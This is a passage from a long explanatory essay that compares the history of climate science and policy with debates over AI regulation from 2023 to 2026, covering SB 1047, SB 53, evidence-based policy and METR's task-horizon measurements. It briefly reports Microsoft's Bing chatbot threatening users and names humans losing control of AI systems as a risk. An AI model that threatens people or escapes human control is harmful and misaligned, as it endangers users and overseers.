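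Decades of research left the range unchanged but gave scientists better evidence for it. Some people took the unchanged range as a sign that scientists had learned very little. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, told Hausfather that this was wrong, because the Charney panel's estimate of its own uncertainty was "way, way too small". The panel had so little evidence that its range should have been much wider.

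The panel's central estimate of 3°C has held up well, through either luck or judgment that was better than the evidence behind it. This is consistent with Dessler's point, which was about how much confidence the evidence justified. He also suspected in 2018 that the range had come to overstate the uncertainty, and the assessment described in Carbon Brief's guest post supported that view two years later.

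That assessment estimated how probable all the evidence would be at each possible sensitivity, combining the physics of feedbacks, the warming measured so far and the climates of the distant past. A sensitivity below 1.5°C would require an undiscovered cooling effect from clouds and almost no cooling from pollution. A sensitivity above 4.5°C is hard to reconcile with the last ice age, when the planet was only about 3 to 7°C colder. The assessment's likely range was 2.6 to 4.1°C, with less than a 5 per cent chance of a value below 2°C. In 2021 the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, according to its *Chapter 1*.

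A simple formula shows what the narrower range is worth. If S is the sensitivity and 280 parts per million the pre-industrial concentration, the concentration of carbon dioxide that eventually causes 2°C of warming is

$$C = 280\times 2^{\,2/S}$$

Under the old range for climate sensitivity, the carbon dioxide concentration that would eventually cause 2°C of warming was between 381 and 706 parts per million. Under the new range, it is between 396 and 488. These figures leave out other greenhouse gases and the cooling from pollution. The concentration was already about 416 in 2020, so scientists have mostly ruled out the possibility that governments had plenty of time.

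The IPCC has not revised its range since, and individual studies still disagree. *Climate Sensitivity*, a blog post by justdean, compares two recent estimates from ice-age evidence, one of 4.8°C, give or take 1.2, and one of 2.1 to 4.1°C. In *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, Sherwood and Forest (2024) doubt claims of a narrower range because single studies tend not to account for uncertainty in their own methods.

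Satellite data have strengthened the case against low estimates of climate sensitivity. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models*, Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025) compared models with the growing gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off. Models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C cannot reproduce the measurements, according to a summary by CICERO, a Norwegian climate institute. In *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance*, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) found the best match at 3 to 5°C, although most of their 30 models underestimated how fast the gap was growing.

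Hausfather cites a study in which a climate sensitivity close to 2°C postpones the deadline for net zero emissions under the Paris goals by only a decade or so. By that measure, governments waited 29 years for a number that could have moved their deadline by about ten years. Knowing it would have mattered more in 1992, when emissions were lower and looser limits were under discussion.

The uncertainty was also a reason for more caution. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, point out that damage rises faster than temperature. If it rises with the square of warming, equal chances of 2°C and 4°C carry the same expected damage as a certain 3.16°C. They therefore warn against reading the lower limit given in 2013 as good news, since it also meant that scientists understood the climate less well than they had thought.

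### When research leads away from the truth

Research between 2007 and 2013 moved the official range away from what scientists now believe, a mild case of the negative learning seen earlier in the ozone forecasts.

Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster introduced the term "negative learning" in 2008 for cases where new information moves scientists' beliefs away from the right answer, and they collected other examples. Assessments from the 1960s to the early 1980s treated melting of the West Antarctic ice sheet as a serious danger. Scientists then lowered their estimates of the risk, until the rapid collapse of sections of an Antarctic ice shelf made them reconsider. In energy forecasting, even the US Atomic Energy Commission's lowest forecast from the mid-1970s for American nuclear capacity in 2000 was more than eight times too high.

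The three researchers also simulated negative learning about the climate. In their model, a feedback unknown to the simulated scientists begins to amplify warming once it passes 1°C. The scientists observe the temperature every decade and update their estimate of climate sensitivity using the standard rules of probability. Because their equations leave out the feedback, they attribute the extra warming to a higher sensitivity and usually become confident in the wrong number.

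In one simulation, forecasts a century ahead got worse despite decades of additional data. A hidden feedback added 40 per cent to long-run warming, so a government that trusted the scientists cut emissions too little until it learned the truth in 2100, at an expected cost of $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars. When the hidden feedback instead reduced long-run warming by 30 per cent, the government cut too much, and the expected loss was about $10 billion. The difference in feedback size explains only part of this hundredfold gap in losses.

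Negative learning, in which new research moves estimates further from the truth, weakens the case for waiting, which assumes that more research makes estimates more accurate. It also weakens the case for committing heavily to an early forecast, since the early model may be the incomplete one. Nobody can recognise negative learning while it is happening, so the safer response is to choose policies that would work tolerably well under several models, including ones that most experts reject.

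Global temperature forecasts have mostly been reliable. The IPCC's 1990 forecast of about 0.3°C of warming per decade was too high, mainly because the scientists expected greenhouse gases to build up faster. Between 1990 and 2017, the heating effect of greenhouse gases and other human influences rose by 1.1 watts per square metre instead of the predicted 1.6. Scaling the forecast down in proportion gives about 0.2°C per decade, close to the actual warming, so a government could reasonably have relied on the IPCC's physics in 1990.

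### Surer science and looser treaties

After 1990, scientists learned to separate human-caused warming from natural variation by looking for patterns that only one cause would produce. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower part and cool the upper part. Measurements match the greenhouse pattern, though ozone loss also cooled the lower stratosphere (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Climate models reproduce the warming since 1970 only if they include human influences.

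If firmer science brought agreement, governments should have accepted stronger commitments as the IPCC became more certain.

| IPCC report | On human causation | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Warming so far could be largely natural | 1992: a non-binding aim for rich countries |
| 1995 | "Discernible" human influence | 1997: binding limits for rich countries |
| 2001 | Recent warming "likely" mostly due to greenhouse gases | 2005: Kyoto takes effect without the United States |
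| 2007 | "Very likely" | 2009: voluntary pledges |
| 2013 | Human influence "extremely likely" the dominant cause | 2015: self-set targets for nearly every country |
| 2021 | Human influence "unequivocal" | 2023: a call to move away from fossil fuels |

The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" for at least 90 and "extremely likely" for at least 95. IPCC (2007) traces the growth of the evidence up to 2001, and Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) covers later changes in wording.

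Governments made their strongest legal commitment, the Kyoto Protocol, in 1997, when scientists had only just detected a human influence on the climate. Wang Qian and Zhai Panmao, in a Chinese review of the IPCC's work, say its 1995 report gave governments important support before they adopted the protocol. That may be right, but governments moved to voluntary pledges at Copenhagen after the much firmer 2007 report, when scientists were 90 per cent sure of the human influence.

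Legal force is only one measure of an agreement's strength. Far more countries have targets under Paris than had them under Kyoto, and projected warming has fallen since Paris. As the science became more certain, more countries took part, but their obligations became looser. Six reports are too few to show a causal link between the science and these changes, especially as China's emissions and solar panel prices were also changing.

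The United States is a clearer test. In June 2017, President Trump announced the country's first exit from the Paris Agreement. In October, the US government published an assessment which found it "extremely likely" that people were the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. Trump carried out the exit anyway.

Many readers also underestimated how sure the scientists had become. Researchers led by David Budescu showed IPCC statements to 10,792 people in 24 countries. When the IPCC called something highly likely, readers assumed a lower probability than the scientists intended, even when shown the official definitions.

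### Companies that campaigned on doubt

Some of the confusion was deliberate. American oil, coal, car and power companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and in the early 1990s it told politicians and journalists that scientists did not understand the role of greenhouse gases well. In 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in an internal paper that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied". Their draft also rejected climate sceptics' main arguments, but the coalition cut that part from the version it approved.

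In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the global warming forecasts that Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method used. On average they predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. They were at least as good as the forecasts of independent scientists. Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

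ExxonMobil expressed more doubt about climate change in its advertising than in its research. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes found that 80 per cent of its internal documents and 83 per cent of its scientists' papers acknowledged human-caused climate change, allowing for reasonable doubts. Only 12 per cent of its paid opinion pieces in the New York Times did so, and 81 per cent expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies misleading the public. Its scientists did publish many of their findings in journals, so the evidence wasn't hidden from governments. But because its own forecasts were so accurate, the company had little reason to say it was waiting for better ones.

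It is harder to show that such campaigns changed policy. The IPCC's 2021 report cites a review of 64 studies of public attitudes to climate change. Political affiliation and corporate influence mattered most in the American studies, while experience of changed weather and concern for other people mattered most in studies of other countries. In talking points for a 2001 meeting with the coalition, State Department officials wrote that President Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the coalition's input. They may have been flattering the coalition, so this is weak evidence by itself.

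Industry used other arguments besides scientific doubt. The slogan of a $13 million advertising campaign before the Kyoto conference was "It's not global and it won't work", an argument about other countries. The Senate's resolution that July rested on similar arguments. Doubt probably helped keep the public from demanding limits, while arguments about cost and China had more influence in Congress.

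### A catastrophe at a known point

Some economists think governments lacked one piece of knowledge, the point at which climate change becomes catastrophic. Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if countries knew this point and could avoid it cheaply enough, "nature herself" would enforce a treaty. No country would gain by cheating, because doing so would bring on the disaster.

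Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, then put any number of them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool earned each member of the group 5 cents. Players first proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. In some groups, the players knew that everybody would lose €15 if the pool held fewer than 150 chips. In others, a spinning wheel decided the size of the loss, the number of chips needed, or both at the end of the game.

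| What the players did not know | Chips pledged per group | Chips paid in | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss (€10 to €20) | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Both failures in the first row happened because a single player broke a pledge. In the last two rows, most players paid less than they had promised.

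The payoffs explain the collapse. When the threshold is known and everyone is contributing 15 chips, a player who holds back saves at most €6 but loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, on top of the usual 5 cents. The group gains €2 from the chip, but the player who contributes it spends €1 and gets back only 20 cents, so each player would rather someone else contributed.

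Less uncertainty would help only if the reduction were large. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups succeeded, as theory predicted, when the threshold was only slightly uncertain, and failed beyond a fairly sharp dividing line. At the stakes of the first experiment, the range would have to shrink from 100 chips to fewer than 16 before an extra chip paid for itself. They cite a range of 350 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide for one possible climate threshold, the survival of the large polar ice sheets, and they think much of this uncertainty cannot be removed.

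The students were all in the same position and played once, whereas countries differ greatly and can watch each other for decades. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a study of whether warning signs help, cites earlier evidence that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. In another experiment, groups coped better if some players signalled early that they were willing to contribute.

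In the games, players who did not know the size of the loss cooperated just as well as those who did. If countries behave like the players, research on how bad a catastrophe would be does little to increase cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend giving countries other reasons to join an agreement, such as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty. They also suggest technical standards that become more attractive as more countries adopt them, as happened with rules for oil tankers.

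### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

Better knowledge can also make agreement harder. The political scientist Oran Young argued in the late 1980s that governments find it easier to agree on rules while they cannot tell how the rules will affect them. Each then has a reason to accept rules that would be fair whatever its position turns out to be. In 1998 the economists Seong-lim Na and Hyun Song Shin modelled negotiations among three countries and found that the countries did better if they negotiated before learning how much each would benefit from cutting pollution, rather than after.

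A simple version shows why. Suppose each of three countries can make a cut that costs it 10 and produces benefits of 12 for the three together. If nobody knows who will benefit, each country expects 4 from every cut. When all three cut, each expects 12 for a cost of 10. If one pulls out, the other two expect only 8 each, which is less than their cost, so they will stop too. No country therefore gains by leaving.

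Now suppose scientists discover that each cut is worth 8 to the first country, 4 to the second and nothing to the third. The third country leaves the treaty. The two remaining cuts would bring the second country only 8, less than the 10 its own cut costs, so it leaves too. The first country won't pay 10 for a benefit of 8, so the treaty collapses, even though all three cuts together would bring a total benefit of 36 for a cost of 30. The first country could save the treaty by paying the third to stay, much as rich countries paid poorer ones to give up CFCs.

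In this example, signing early helps only if countries stay in the treaty after they find out who benefits. Canada left Kyoto when complying became expensive, and countries might also have left a climate treaty they had signed before knowing who would benefit.

During the 1992 climate negotiations, most governments could not tell how badly warming would hurt them, because the IPCC had little confidence in its regional forecasts. But coal and oil producers already had a good idea of what emissions limits would cost them, and low-lying islands knew that they would be among the first to suffer from warming. Young's argument is therefore at most a weak reason to think that an earlier agreement would have been easier.

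The two theories are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Countries cooperate more easily when they know where the danger begins, but learning who will suffer most can make agreement harder. After 1992 scientists learned a great deal about the cause of warming, but neither theory treats uncertainty about the cause as the obstacle to cooperation. Scientists also learned more about regional effects, including temporary benefits for some places. The points at which ice sheets collapse remain deeply uncertain.

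## The climate record in the debate on AI rules, 2023 to 2026

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm, overseen by a new state board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and the argument over his reasons brought tobacco and fossil fuels into the debate on AI rules.

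In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he objected to judging a model's danger by its size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model might prove as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill put strict duties on large models even when they did harmless work. He wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI's abilities are heading. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was already working on one with Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and others.

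Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a press release that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis, and added that nobody can enforce AI companies' voluntary promises. Newsom had not said which finding would change his mind, but he had asked for a specific study, so others could later check what he did with it.

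### The case for evidence first

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers took a similar position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policy requires strong evidence of the risk it addresses, because a law based on a misunderstanding can do more harm than good. They pointed out that American and European rules already used thresholds of computing power without solid evidence for the numbers chosen.

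They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also wanted more transparency from developers, an early warning system, and a blueprint that matches possible discoveries to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a discovery is could still agree on what to do if somebody makes it. President Bush's advisers never seem to have offered anything like this when they asked for firmer climate science.

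In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Martin Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed any departure from existing rules until the marginal risks are understood. He argued that existing law already covers AI, as it covers every other computer system. He accepted that the early internet created new dangers, such as self-spreading worms, and that governments rightly changed their policies in response. But he said attempts to "regulate math" or put back doors into encryption failed, and may have weakened security. He also recalled that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect. In an interview with Fortune (2024), he acknowledged that a venture capitalist is biased and should not drive the conversation.

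GPT-2 is a reasonable example to cite against premature alarm, but it is weak evidence about later models. Casado's argument therefore needs new support each time a more capable model comes out.

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against acting on extreme risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they ask how a forecaster could justify an estimate of the risk of extinction. Insurers use records of past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and thousands of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was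 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among forecasting specialists.

Forecasters' track records don't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, detecting this error reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts.

The choice of forecast can determine whether a measure is worth adopting. Suppose a measure would remove the risk entirely and cost 1 per cent as much as the harm. It is worth adopting if the risk is 3 per cent but not if it is 0.38 per cent. A measure that costs a tenth as much is worth adopting at either figure, provided it removes a little over a quarter of the risk. People who disagree about the probability can therefore still agree on cheap measures.

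Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would put the burden of proof on anyone proposing restrictions. They still want governments to act, and in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend "resilience", which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Many of the measures, such as transparency requirements, incident reporting, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, are what climate officials in 1989 called no-regrets policies.

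They oppose limits on who may build or distribute powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, so enforcement would have to grow increasingly draconian, and that relying on a few companies' models would leave the world exposed to those models' weaknesses. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they accepted that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted but wanted a stronger justification for them, especially where a less restrictive alternative exists.

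A reader of the essay on probabilities objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development would increase it. Jacoby and Prinn made much the same point about climate change in 1994, and it seems right for AI too. The objection doesn't refute the political argument, but that argument sets a high bar for regulation. Reasonable chemists still disagreed about CFCs when the United States banned them from most aerosols in 1978, so a strict version of the principle might have prevented the ban.

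### Tobacco, fossil fuels and biased evidence

The newsletter Transformer noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe at all, and described the subtext as a wish to leave such risks alone until more is known. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell took up the criticism in February 2025 in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that a government that demands too much evidence before it regulates will have a harder time getting it, because AI companies hold much of it.

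"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" compares calls for more evidence on AI with a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change. It quotes three similar-sounding statements without naming the speakers and invites the reader to guess the subject of each. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, and one from the physicist Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990.

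The exercise is clever but proves little, since an honest sceptic and a hired one would use much the same words. Exxon's public doubts were discredited because its own scientists had forecast the warming accurately. Completing the parallel would require evidence that AI companies deny in public what they know in private. Some such denial may exist, but according to the article in Resources, AI companies have pushed for federal intervention for years.

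The complaint about conflicts of interest is more concrete. Five of the seventeen researchers who wrote the 2024 statement, including Meta's vice president of AI research and a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, had commercial ties that it did not disclose. Readers should have known this, although it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Casper and his co-authors then explain why the available evidence is likely to understate harm. Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can easily train a model to stop insulting a group of people, but subtler prejudice remains. A study of safety tests found that many mostly measured how capable a model was. Finally, a harm without precedent leaves no evidence beforehand. Similarly, the space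 shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights reassured engineers before it was destroyed on its tenth.

Other biases come from the researchers. They live mostly in a few countries, so their work on fairness can overlook divisions such as caste in India. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers found far more concern with performance than with ethics or users' rights. Most of the academic computer scientists in another study had worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

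Narayanan and Kapoor describe biases in the opposite direction. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Both accounts are plausible because they concern different evidence. A government should probably suspect that company tests understate the danger and that surveys of AI researchers overstate it.

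### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and his co-authors propose that whether ignorance justifies delay depends on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they work, for instance by making them document and report what they do. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a required nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone the ban but is a reason to require the label sooner.

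The dispute over computing thresholds is an example. A badly chosen threshold could do real damage if a government bans certain uses of every model above it, but if the government only requires developers to register those models, a few companies fill in unnecessary forms. The paper treats this burden as negligible without estimating it, which is reasonable for registration but less clearly so for outside audits.

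The fifteen measures it recommends would all produce evidence. Governments would set up AI institutes and register the most powerful models. Developers would document each model's intended behaviour and risks, their plans for reducing those risks, and their security, computing power and shutdown procedures. They would also submit to outside risk assessments, monitor how people use their models and report serious incidents. The public would see redacted versions of the documents. The remaining measures would label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and let courts compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors.

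The emphasis on documents has a legal explanation. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer can use the record in court. A company that looks carefully for risks may therefore be worse off than one that doesn't look. If every developer has to keep records, none can gain an advantage by not keeping them, and a company whose precautions look worse than its rivals' has a reason to improve them.

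The paper scored seven jurisdictions on these measures as they stood in February 2025. These are the totals.

| | Adopted in full | Adopted in part | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

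The only measure that Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had fully in place was an AI institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents.

Casper and his co-authors concede to people who want to wait that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, though they don't think it always does. A cap on emissions is a substantive rule, so their paper uses the fossil-fuel industry as a warning without showing that governments should have set binding limits in 1992. It also doesn't directly support a licensing system or a halt to AI development.

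The climate convention of 1992 was itself largely process regulation. Its reporting duties helped make later limits checkable, but emissions kept rising. A country could adopt all fifteen measures for AI and still be roughly where climate negotiators were in 1992.

### What California did with the evidence

By the summer of 2025 the two sides had moved closer. In July all seventeen researchers and three others published a longer article in *Science*. This time they acknowledged that tobacco companies had exploited uncertainty and that fossil fuel companies had misled the public, and they listed their own ties to companies. Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* that policy should speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments.

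The article cites a scientific assessment, modelled partly on the IPCC, that sorts AI risks by how well established they are. AI already causes harm through scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations. The evidence is only partial for large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and humans losing control of AI systems. The researchers recommend testing models before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and giving outside researchers legal protection. Most of these recommendations overlap with the fifteen measures.

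Two of the three new co-authors had just led California's expert report on frontier AI with Fei-Fei Li. Newsom had commissioned the report after the veto, and it appeared in June 2025. It cited tobacco and fossil fuels as examples of industries that knew more about their products' dangers than they disclosed. It recommended transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

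On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they secure their models. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law protects employees who report dangers. It covers at least five of the fifteen measures.

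In California, then, Newsom asked for better evidence, received it and acted on it within a year. The wait seems to have done little harm, but the state gave up SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mainly requires developers to explain their precautions. It is hard to say how much of the change came from the expert report and how much from the wish to pass a bill that Newsom would sign.

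### What climate specialists say about AI

The 2026 article in Resources bases its case for early action on an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman. In 2014 Weitzman wrote that a small chance of climate catastrophe can justify strong policy because the risk has a "fat tail", which means that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Suppose that damage can be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and that each doubling of the damage is half as likely as the one before. If damage of 1 has probability p, the expected damage from the first n + 1 cases is

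$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} p\,2^{-k}\times 2^{k}=(n+1)\,p$$

The total keeps growing as worse cases are added, so rare disasters account for most of it. If each doubling is only a quarter as likely as the one before, the total stays below 2p, and a government can largely ignore the worst cases.

The policy therefore depends on the shape of the tail. Climate scientists could study it, and by 2021 they had found strong evidence against the highest estimates of climate sensitivity. There are only forecasts for extinction by AI, and some differ by a factor of more than 100. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. Weitzman's argument is a reason to take AI catastrophes seriously, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend or on what.

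The Resources article adds that the worst climate risks are decades or centuries away, while some AI experts expect catastrophe within several years, so work to reduce AI risk has to start now. The author also admits that climate economists have designed many good policies, such as carbon prices, that Congress has never adopted.

Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance and forecasting, is more worried about lock-in. In *Governing the Unprecedented*, she argues that the time for setting rules shrinks once a technology attracts large investments, and that governments will have few options left if they wait until capable models are running throughout their infrastructure. She wants to require developers to get a licence before deployment, which goes well beyond process regulation. Her example of successful precaution, the Montreal Protocol, supports her only in part, because governments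 agreed on binding limits after the ozone hole was discovered, and she is asking them to act before any comparable shock.

A climate specialist who read a related article by Schwab thought many of the parallels were true but offered few "actionable implications". They mostly seemed to show how hard it is to act wisely on fast-moving problems. Schwab agreed that the article was more of a diagnosis and suggested three steps:

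1. Make tests for dangerous abilities legally binding, so that a model which crosses a threshold cannot be deployed.
2. Make it costly for countries to leave any AI treaty, for example by limiting their access to markets.
3. Take proposals through the political contacts that climate groups have spent decades building.

The second step has the best support in the climate record, because Canada left Kyoto without penalty while the ozone treaty used trade restrictions. The first step has less support. Schwab says the ozone treaty worked because scientists gave governments measurable indicators, but the official forecasts of ozone loss were erratic and the first cut was a political compromise. She also concedes that benchmarks are not easy to set for AI because it changes so fast.

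Other writers draw conflicting lessons from the climate record, which seems to serve as either a warning or a model depending on whether they look at emissions or at institutions. A climate campaigner warns in *Notes from the other existential risk* that people working on AI safety may have less time to learn from their mistakes. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* advises against panic and recommends building organisations and political relationships over the long term. Chatonsky (2026) writes in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* that the response to climate change, though still inadequate, looks enormous beside the response to AI.

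### Summits and an AI version of Paris

Governments have held regular AI summits since the one at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* compares them with the UN climate conferences. The early climate conferences took place before the science was settled, and one of them produced the Kyoto Protocol. This suggests that governments can act on AI while experts still disagree about whether severe harm is years or decades away.

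Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) is more pessimistic about summits. The London policy institute thinks rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis, as when the Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety. The ozone hole also fits this pattern, but earlier cheap steps made the quick response to it possible, so expecting a crisis is a reason to prepare for one. If the first crisis is loss of control over an AI system, one of the institute's own examples, there may be little opportunity to negotiate afterwards.

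Some writers want an AI agreement modelled on the Paris Agreement. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* attributes the climate agreement's wide membership to the freedom it gives countries to set their own targets. The article acknowledges that countries can promise too little, and that they hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. It also reports that most experts who compare AI and climate would rather have a scientific body like the IPCC than a treaty.

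In *What AI Governance Demands* (2026), Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes combining the Paris model with methods from nuclear arms control. The agreement would include evolving national commitments, common definitions of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and independent testing of dangerous systems. Political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments.

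That last provision would make it very different from the Paris Agreement, which nearly every country joined partly because it had no penalties. Palacio's version would be stronger if governments accepted it, but the climate talks give little reason to expect that the United States and China would. A closer copy of the Paris Agreement would be easier to join, but it might add as little to existing policies as the Paris targets for 2030 and 2035 do.

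### The rules in December 2026

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Process regulation in the United States is thus formally voluntary, but officials have shown that they can keep a model off the market.

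The Trump administration's AI testing framework gives people outside the government little evidence. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Researchers and voters can't tell what the tests have found or which result would lead officials to block a model.

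SB 53 has been in force in California since January 2026, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act also bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but none of these laws limits how capable a model may be.

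LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and warns that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. The European reporting duty is stronger but has important gaps. The article also mentions two cases from May and June 2026 that illustrate the danger of underreporting. If companies can leave incidents like these unreported, a low number of known harms is weak evidence that their models are safe.

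Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and wants governments to have the power to investigate serious incidents. Governments would need trained staff for this. Another LawAI paper argues that building this capacity will take years, so governments must begin before the most powerful systems exist. On 8 June 2026, more than two and a half years after the Bletchley summit, Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI Security Institute.

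## Where AI and climate differ and how that changes the argument

The history of climate policy can guide AI policy only if AI shares the features that made delay on climate harmful. AI shares some of these features and differs on others, and the differences strengthen the case for acting early in some respects and weaken it in others.

### How fast the danger grows and how fast people learn

The planet warms by about 0.2°C a decade, and scientists took from 1979 to 2021 to narrow their range for climate sensitivity. Governments that waited for climate evidence were therefore waiting on slow research while the danger also grew slowly. AI risks and the research on them are both developing much faster.

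METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then works out each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

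California took a year to get from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53, which is quick for a legislature. If the length of tasks AI models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it could grow tenfold in that time, from one working day to two working weeks.

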